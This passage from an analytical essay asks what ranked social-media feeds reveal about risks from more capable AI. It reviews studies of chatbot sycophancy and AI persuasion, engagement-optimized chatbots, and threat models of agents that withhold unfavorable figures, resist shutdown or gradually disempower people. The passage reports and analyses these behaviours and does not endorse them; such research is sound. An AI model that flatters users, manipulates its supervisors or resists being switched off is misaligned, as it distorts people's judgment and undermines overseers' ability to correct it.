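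The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows the estimated effect of getting flattery instead of criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

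| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Participants trusted a reply more when told that a human had written it, but flattery affected their judgment just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

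These ratings weaken the case for replacing clicks with surveys. The participants had time to consider the replies and still rated the flattering ones as better advice. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". A company that replaced the thumbs-up with a thoughtful survey might still train its chatbot to flatter people. The survey would work better if users took it after seeing the results of the advice.

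The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The studies also measured people's intentions after one conversation, so they do not show whether flattery damages relationships over months or whether people actually return to chatbots that flatter them.

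### Is approval to blame?

Some of this flattery may not come from training for approval. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of polite agreement. Williams and colleagues considered it unclear how much sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning.

Research in late 2026 has examined this question by testing the same model at successive stages of training, as in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which disputes the usual explanation, uses three measures: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it repeats the user's opinions, and how often it excuses people whom a Reddit community had blamed. A single score for "sycophancy" can mislead because a model could do well on one measure and badly on another.

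Training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to an April 2026 paper in Nature that *Pander Score* (2026) cites. A company that trains its chatbot to be friendly could therefore make it flattering too, even without using any user ratings.

### Models that researchers told to persuade

The largest experiments on whether chatbots can change people's opinions appeared in December 2025. Researchers instructed the models to persuade people, so the results show how persuasive chatbots can be when told to persuade. They do not show whether commercial training for engagement or approval leads chatbots to persuade people without such instructions.

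Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with British adults about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after conversations that averaged nine minutes. Lin and colleagues, writing in Nature, tested whether chatbots could win support for candidates in three national elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) review both studies in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* includes further figures from one of Lin's co-authors.

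| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 in Britain | 2,306 in the US, over 1,500 in Canada, over 2,100 in Poland |
| Subject | 707 political issues | Leading candidates in 2024 and 2025 |
| Shift on a 100-point scale | 9.4 on average | US: 3.9 toward Harris among likely Trump voters, 2.3 toward Trump among likely Harris voters. Canada and Poland: about three times as large |
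| Share of the effect left after a month | 36–42% (GPT-4o) | About one-third |
| Accuracy | 81% of claims accurate | Mostly accurate, with more errors in support of right-leaning candidates |

Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 2.9 points. These figures imply that the conversations had a total effect of about 10 points, of which roughly four would remain after a month. The shifts that Lin and colleagues found in the United States were smaller, but still about four times the measured effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

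The chatbots persuaded people mainly by citing facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories or make moral appeals. When Lin and colleagues prevented the chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points to the persuasive effect in the British experiments.

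The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Instructing a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

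One part of the British study comes closer to Russell's argument. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and raised one small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points. Ordinary methods can therefore find persuasive messages when a system is scored on changing people's minds. But the researchers chose that score, and Russell's argument requires a system scored on clicks to learn to change minds because doing so brings more clicks.

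*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. But people outside a study may not want to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai note that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

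### Engagement as a target for chatbots

At least one company has used engagement itself to improve a chatbot. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, whose app offers conversations with AI characters, trained a model to predict which replies would keep users talking. The chatbot discarded replies that the model rated as unlikely to do so, much as the persuasive models later did with their own low-rated replies. In tests on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. These gains are far larger than those YouTube and Kuaishou reported from their feeds, though Chai started with a much less polished product. The tests did not measure whether users were better off or whether the chatbot had changed them.

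Advertising gives companies another reason to want long conversations. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said they would not influence the answers and that it did not optimize for time spent in the app. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, and a company that does not optimize for time may still reward longer use indirectly by training on approval. O'Brien reported that OpenAI also said it would regularly poll users of its Sora video app about their well-being. Such polls might detect harm that ratings of individual answers miss.

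### Firmer support than in feeds

Chatbots provide firmer evidence than feeds do of proxy failure, attitude change and, with a large qualification, learned manipulation. For proxy failure, OpenAI itself linked a reward based on user approval to behavior that it then withdrew, and Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred advice that distorted their judgment. The evidence from feeds was more mixed.

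The evidence that chatbots change attitudes is also stronger than the evidence that feeds do. Talking to a persuasive chatbot for a few minutes shifted people's opinions by several points. Among the experiments that changed whole feeds, only the one on X found a shift in political opinions. The study by Cheng and colleagues is closer to everyday use than the persuasion experiments, because its flattering chatbot behaved much like commercial ones and was not instructed to win a political argument.

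Williams and colleagues showed that actual language models can learn to manipulate users when trained on user approval, which no study has shown for a deployed feed. But Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and there is no comparable evidence from a live chatbot.

The other three predictions lack this advantage. GPT-4o sometimes fueled anger, but nobody measured whether approval training made hostile or extreme messages more common overall. The election chatbots most affected people who opposed the promoted candidate, and moved them toward the other side rather than further from it. No study has yet compared whole societies with and without chatbots trained on user approval.

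## What the record implies for arguments about more capable AI

Alignment researchers are interested in feeds mainly for what they might reveal about more powerful systems. In *Human Compatible*, Russell blames "a few lines of code" for several political disasters and then writes, "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." This inference assumes that simple algorithms already manipulate people and that more intelligent ones would do so more effectively.

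No published study has shown a deployed feed learning to manipulate its users, so an inference from such manipulation to more capable AI starts from an unproven claim. A more modest version starts from proxy failure, which has much better support. If simple algorithms serve people badly when given the wrong target, more capable ones might serve them far worse.

It is also unclear how much intelligence matters. Russell himself writes that feed algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the whole world because they directly influence billions of people. If the harm comes from this reach, a more intelligent feed with the same audience might not be much more harmful.

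A more capable feed might be better for its users. A ranker that only counts clicks can't distinguish a useful headline from clickbait, but a language model can ask people what they want to see. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on a chapter of the book, Russell gives a reason to doubt that greater capability alone would bring this improvement. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Making a self-driving car a better driver, Russell writes, won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, a feed that understood people better would use that understanding to get more clicks if clicks were still its goal. Users would reliably benefit only if engineers also gave it a better goal.

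The article mentions feeds in one sentence. The rest of its argument is that people cannot specify their goals completely, and that a machine far more capable than people would be hard to stop. If feeds turned out not to manipulate anyone, the argument would have one fewer example but the same main premises.

### Feeds and agents compared

An AI agent, in the current sense of the term, is a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Most are built around a language model. Agents differ from feeds in several ways that affect how much the evidence about feeds applies to them.

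| | Feed | Advanced AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Chooses and orders existing posts | Writes messages, runs code, contacts people, spends money |
| Planning horizon | Usually the next response, though 60 days for Spotify's podcasts | As long as the task, possibly including steps it has never tried |
| Model of the person | Numbers that predict engagement | General knowledge of people, plus whatever it learns about this one |
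| Speed of feedback | Seconds for a click, months for a lasting change in taste | Seconds for a reply, much longer for the results of a large task |
| Ease of changing the system | Engineers edit a weight or restore an old version | Engineers can do the same, but some effects may be permanent and a very capable agent might resist |

An agent can influence people in more ways than a feed can. An agent that needs a manager to approve a purchase could write a persuasive memo, leave out the unfavorable figures and ask late on a Friday afternoon. A feed optimized for the same approval could only show the manager existing articles about the product. An agent can also do harm without influencing anyone, for example by deleting the wrong files, and studies of feeds provide no evidence about that kind of harm.

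An agent may also understand the manager better than a feed understands its users. A feed may have years of data on what someone watches, but an agent could infer from three emails that the manager hates conflict. It is uncertain how much this would help, because in the British persuasion experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive.

Quick feedback can help both an AI system and its operator. A feed receives billions of clicks, which suits learning by trial and error, but any change in its users takes a long time to show. An agent gets far fewer attempts with any one supervisor, but the supervisor's approval or disapproval comes immediately. Among operators, OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, while Facebook needed up to two years to see that removing its quality measures had made users less active.

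Companies have always been able to change their feeds. When they were slow to fix a problem, managers had either not noticed it or not wanted to pay for the solution. Russell expects that a superintelligent system, by contrast, would foresee that people might switch it off and would take steps to prevent this, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. He compares trying to switch it off to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares."

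The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard." The evidence from feeds cannot settle whether they are right, because no feed has had the means to resist its engineers.

The comparison somewhat supports Russell's inference, because agents have more ways to influence people than feeds do. But the same differences make it harder to predict an agent's behavior from a feed's.

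### Does a feed make plans?

Rohin Shah made a similar objection in 2021. He argued that the core worry in alignment is an AI system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations. Recommender systems do not do this, so he expected little of the work on them to carry over, and thought that people who cared about alignment should work on it directly.

Ivan Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could produce and carry out complex, novel sequences of actions toward an objective. He added that live platforms constantly present new situations, unlike the toy environments where alignment researchers usually run tests. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. Shah thought most reinforcement learning systems were better understood as repeating what had worked before, and that only the very largest, such as DeepMind's game-playing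 program AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

The engineering papers mostly support Shah. Even the systems with long horizons, such as Spotify's, had little room to invent a plan.

However, a system can learn to manipulate people without planning in Shah's sense. The simulated recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans found a multi-stage strategy by trial and error. It could do this because it practiced extensively on simulated users who all followed the same simple rules.

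A system that repeats past successes has to come across manipulation by chance and be rewarded for it often enough to adopt it, so its operator may notice the early attempts. A system that plans could work out without practice that misleading its supervisor would help, and do so for the first time when the stakes were high. Its operator could not foresee this even from a perfect record of how feeds have behaved.

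Vendrov and Nixon also expected lessons from feeds because intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to game the big platforms. This reason holds whether or not feeds make plans. Some of these attackers can spy on the company or exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, and they have far more resources than any internal testing team, so they test a platform's defenses in ways no laboratory could. Vendrov and Nixon also warned that progress on feeds could be misused, since a method for reducing anger can also increase it, and that it could create false confidence, since the methods might stop working above some level of capability.

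### How much should a null result count?

A study that finds no effect could create the same false confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a finding in weak systems should change someone's view of strong ones.

Let H be the hypothesis that optimizing a proxy through people produces manipulation once systems are capable enough. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 0.5. If H is true, today's feeds may still be too weak to manipulate anyone, so there is a 0.7 chance that they show no effect. If H is false, that chance is 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for manipulation that arises for some reason peculiar to feeds. After a null result, the probability of H is:

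(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 0.44

A positive result would have raised it to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Before the study, this person expected a null result with probability 0.8 and a positive one with probability 0.2. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.8 × 0.4375 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.5, the probability they started with.

This is true of any study. If someone could predict that a study would on average raise their confidence in H, they should already be more confident. So anyone who would have counted a positive finding as support for H must count a null finding against it. Here the null finding lowers their confidence much less than a positive one would have raised it, because they mostly expected it.

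A null result has a much larger effect on someone who believes that today's feeds already manipulate people strongly. This person might give a null result a probability of 0.2 if the belief is true and 0.9 if it is false. If their confidence in the belief starts at 0.5, a null result lowers it to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. Russell's claim in *Human Compatible* is of this stronger kind.

Russell rejects the argument that AI must be safe because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He is right, because calculators would be harmless whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Someone could likewise argue that recommender systems are too weak to be evidence about more capable AI, so their record should not change anyone's view of it. But that person would then have to stop citing recommender systems as a warning.

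A better reason for a smaller update is that studies can miss real effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, which Narayanan co-wrote, illustrates this with an electricity grid. Suppose researchers create surges in demand at a few random substations to test whether surges cause blackouts. The rest of the grid compensates, so there are no blackouts. If they create surges at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Both experiments find no difference between the groups, although surges do cause blackouts.

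The paper also points out that if researchers asked long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week, the users would stay about as fluent as before, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Meta's experiments on long-time users have the same problem.

If studies detect a real effect only half the time, a null result is common whether or not the effect exists, so it should change people's views less.

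| Belief, starting at 0.5 | After a null result, if studies always detect an effect | If they detect it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Capable enough systems will manipulate people (H) | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Today's feeds already manipulate people strongly | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The real evidence on learned manipulation is probably closer to what the right-hand column describes, or even weaker, because neither Meta's experiments nor the companies' own tests checked for it.

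Evidence from more capable systems can also outweigh a null result from weak ones. Language models have learned to manipulate simulated users who reward manipulation. If that finding were twice as likely if H is true as if it is false, it would raise the probability of H from 0.44 to about 0.61. The factor of two is a guess and should perhaps be smaller, because the researchers designed the simulated users to have weaknesses.

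### What people conclude from feeds

Russell and Altman both treat feeds as a warning that proxies fail when powerful systems optimize them at scale. This conclusion has the best support, since Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI all had to abandon or correct signals that produced bad results. Russell goes further and argues that engineers must stop building machines that optimize a fixed objective, a practice he calls "simply bad engineering."

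In practice, companies kept revising the objectives of their feeds. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much time there is to make corrections. Companies often took years to correct a feed, and they could do so because early mistakes did not prevent later repairs. A mistake by an agent with control over important systems might be harder to undo.

Other writers think the alarm about feeds goes beyond the evidence. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) identifies three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for this, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization.

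Williams argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that many of America's problems with truth and trust are older than social media. A 1964 study, for example, estimated that about 70% of voters could not name the party that controlled Congress. Williams has "moderately strong" confidence that social media is not the main cause of today's problems, but accepts that it may amplify fringe voices and help radicalize some people. He also cites research that found the best predictor of alarm about misinformation was the belief that distant other people, as opposed to one's own family and friends, are easily fooled.

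The same algorithm can affect two groups differently if the posts available to them differ, or if they react differently to the same posts. Switching on X's algorithm, for example, moved opinion in a conservative direction but hardly changed Democrats' views. This weakens one of Williams's arguments against blaming algorithms, which is that platforms run the same ones for liberals and conservatives, yet the worst problems are concentrated on the right.

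Williams and Russell could each be partly right, because they make different claims. Feeds may be a minor cause of America's political troubles and still be a good example of a system with the wrong target.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly skeptical about prediction. They argue in AI as Normal Technology that a technology's social effects emerge from complex interactions with people, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. Their example is a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which was remarkably accurate about how AI would develop but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo later conceded. They add that by September 2025 the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized, while the harm from flattering chatbots had surprised most observers.

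Micah Carroll had modeled how recommenders might manipulate their users. In 2024, before the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering, he helped show that training chatbots on user approval could make them manipulative. Research on feeds had thus led to a useful warning about the effects of a training method, although it could not predict their consequences for society.

Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast the incentives in social media with those in aviation and self-driving cars, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay behind the newsletter. After a crash, people can usually establish who was responsible, so companies have a financial reason to be careful. Harm from a feed is much harder to trace. By this reasoning, an agent that sends money to the wrong account is an easier problem than one whose advice slowly makes people worse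 at judging their own conduct. The customer will notice the wrong payment and complain, but harm from the advice would be hard to trace, like harm from a feed.

Their preferred policy is resilience, which means preparing to respond quickly to harms that nobody foresaw. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, proposes ways to improve resilience without extraordinary government powers and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Feeds are a difficult case for this approach because a society can respond quickly only to harms it can measure, and after more than a decade of ranked feeds, researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds have done.

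A more pessimistic view is that feeds are an early sign of people gradually losing influence over their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces that participation, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and competition may prevent anyone from stopping the process.

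Feeds fit part of this account. A Polish party reportedly made its posts more negative to suit Facebook's ranking, and many students stay on platforms they would pay to have everyone leave. In both cases people adapted to a system none of them could change alone. But a feed still depends completely on its users, because without them it would have no data to learn from and the company would have no advertising to sell. Feeds are therefore a better example of people being trapped by one another's choices than of people becoming unnecessary.

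Shah's objection leads to another view, that we can learn very little about agents from feeds. On this view, the lack of evidence that feeds manipulate people is no reason to feel reassured about agents, and proof that they do would be little reason for alarm. That seems right for loss of control, where feeds have no relevant history. It is less convincing for proxy failure, because companies that trained chatbots on user approval ran into a problem very similar to the one with feeds.

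### Making the analogy testable

Much of the confusion comes from combining a mechanism and a harm in one claim, such as "Feeds radicalize people by learning to make them predictable." Feeds could learn to make people predictable without radicalizing them, or could radicalize them in some other way. The mechanism is more likely than the harm to apply to AI agents. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* recommends studying specific design choices instead of the total effect of social media, since no society is likely to give it up.

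It also helps to predict the size of the effect, as Dean Eckles did before seeing Meta's results. Otherwise, critics can cite a small effect as proof of harm while defenders dismiss it as negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since proved more persuasive than elite debaters, but this does not test the prediction directly, because changing one's mind in a debate need not be against one's interests. The prediction would be much easier to check if they set a threshold for "meaningfully" and gave an example of a choice that is against a person's interests.

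Finally, anyone who uses the analogy should be able to name a study that would prove them wrong. Suppose the claim is that agents trained on human approval will learn to lower their reviewers' standards, because lenient reviewers approve more work. Researchers could test this with a harmless task, such as summarizing product reviews:

1. Train one group of agents with the same reviewer for 20 tasks in a row, and reward them for total approval.
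2. Train a second group in the same way, but give them a new reviewer for every task.
3. Test the trained agents on new reviewers, who each work with one agent for 20 tasks.
4. Before and after, have these reviewers grade the same fixed set of summaries.

Both groups of agents would benefit from flattery that wins immediate approval. Only the first group could gain from changing a reviewer's standards, because only its agents would meet the same reviewer again. If the claim is right, reviewers who work with the first group should become more lenient than those who work with the second.

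With about 175 reviewers for each group of agents, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If the difference turned out to be much smaller, people who predicted an effect of that size would have to lower their confidence in the claim, at least for agents like those tested.
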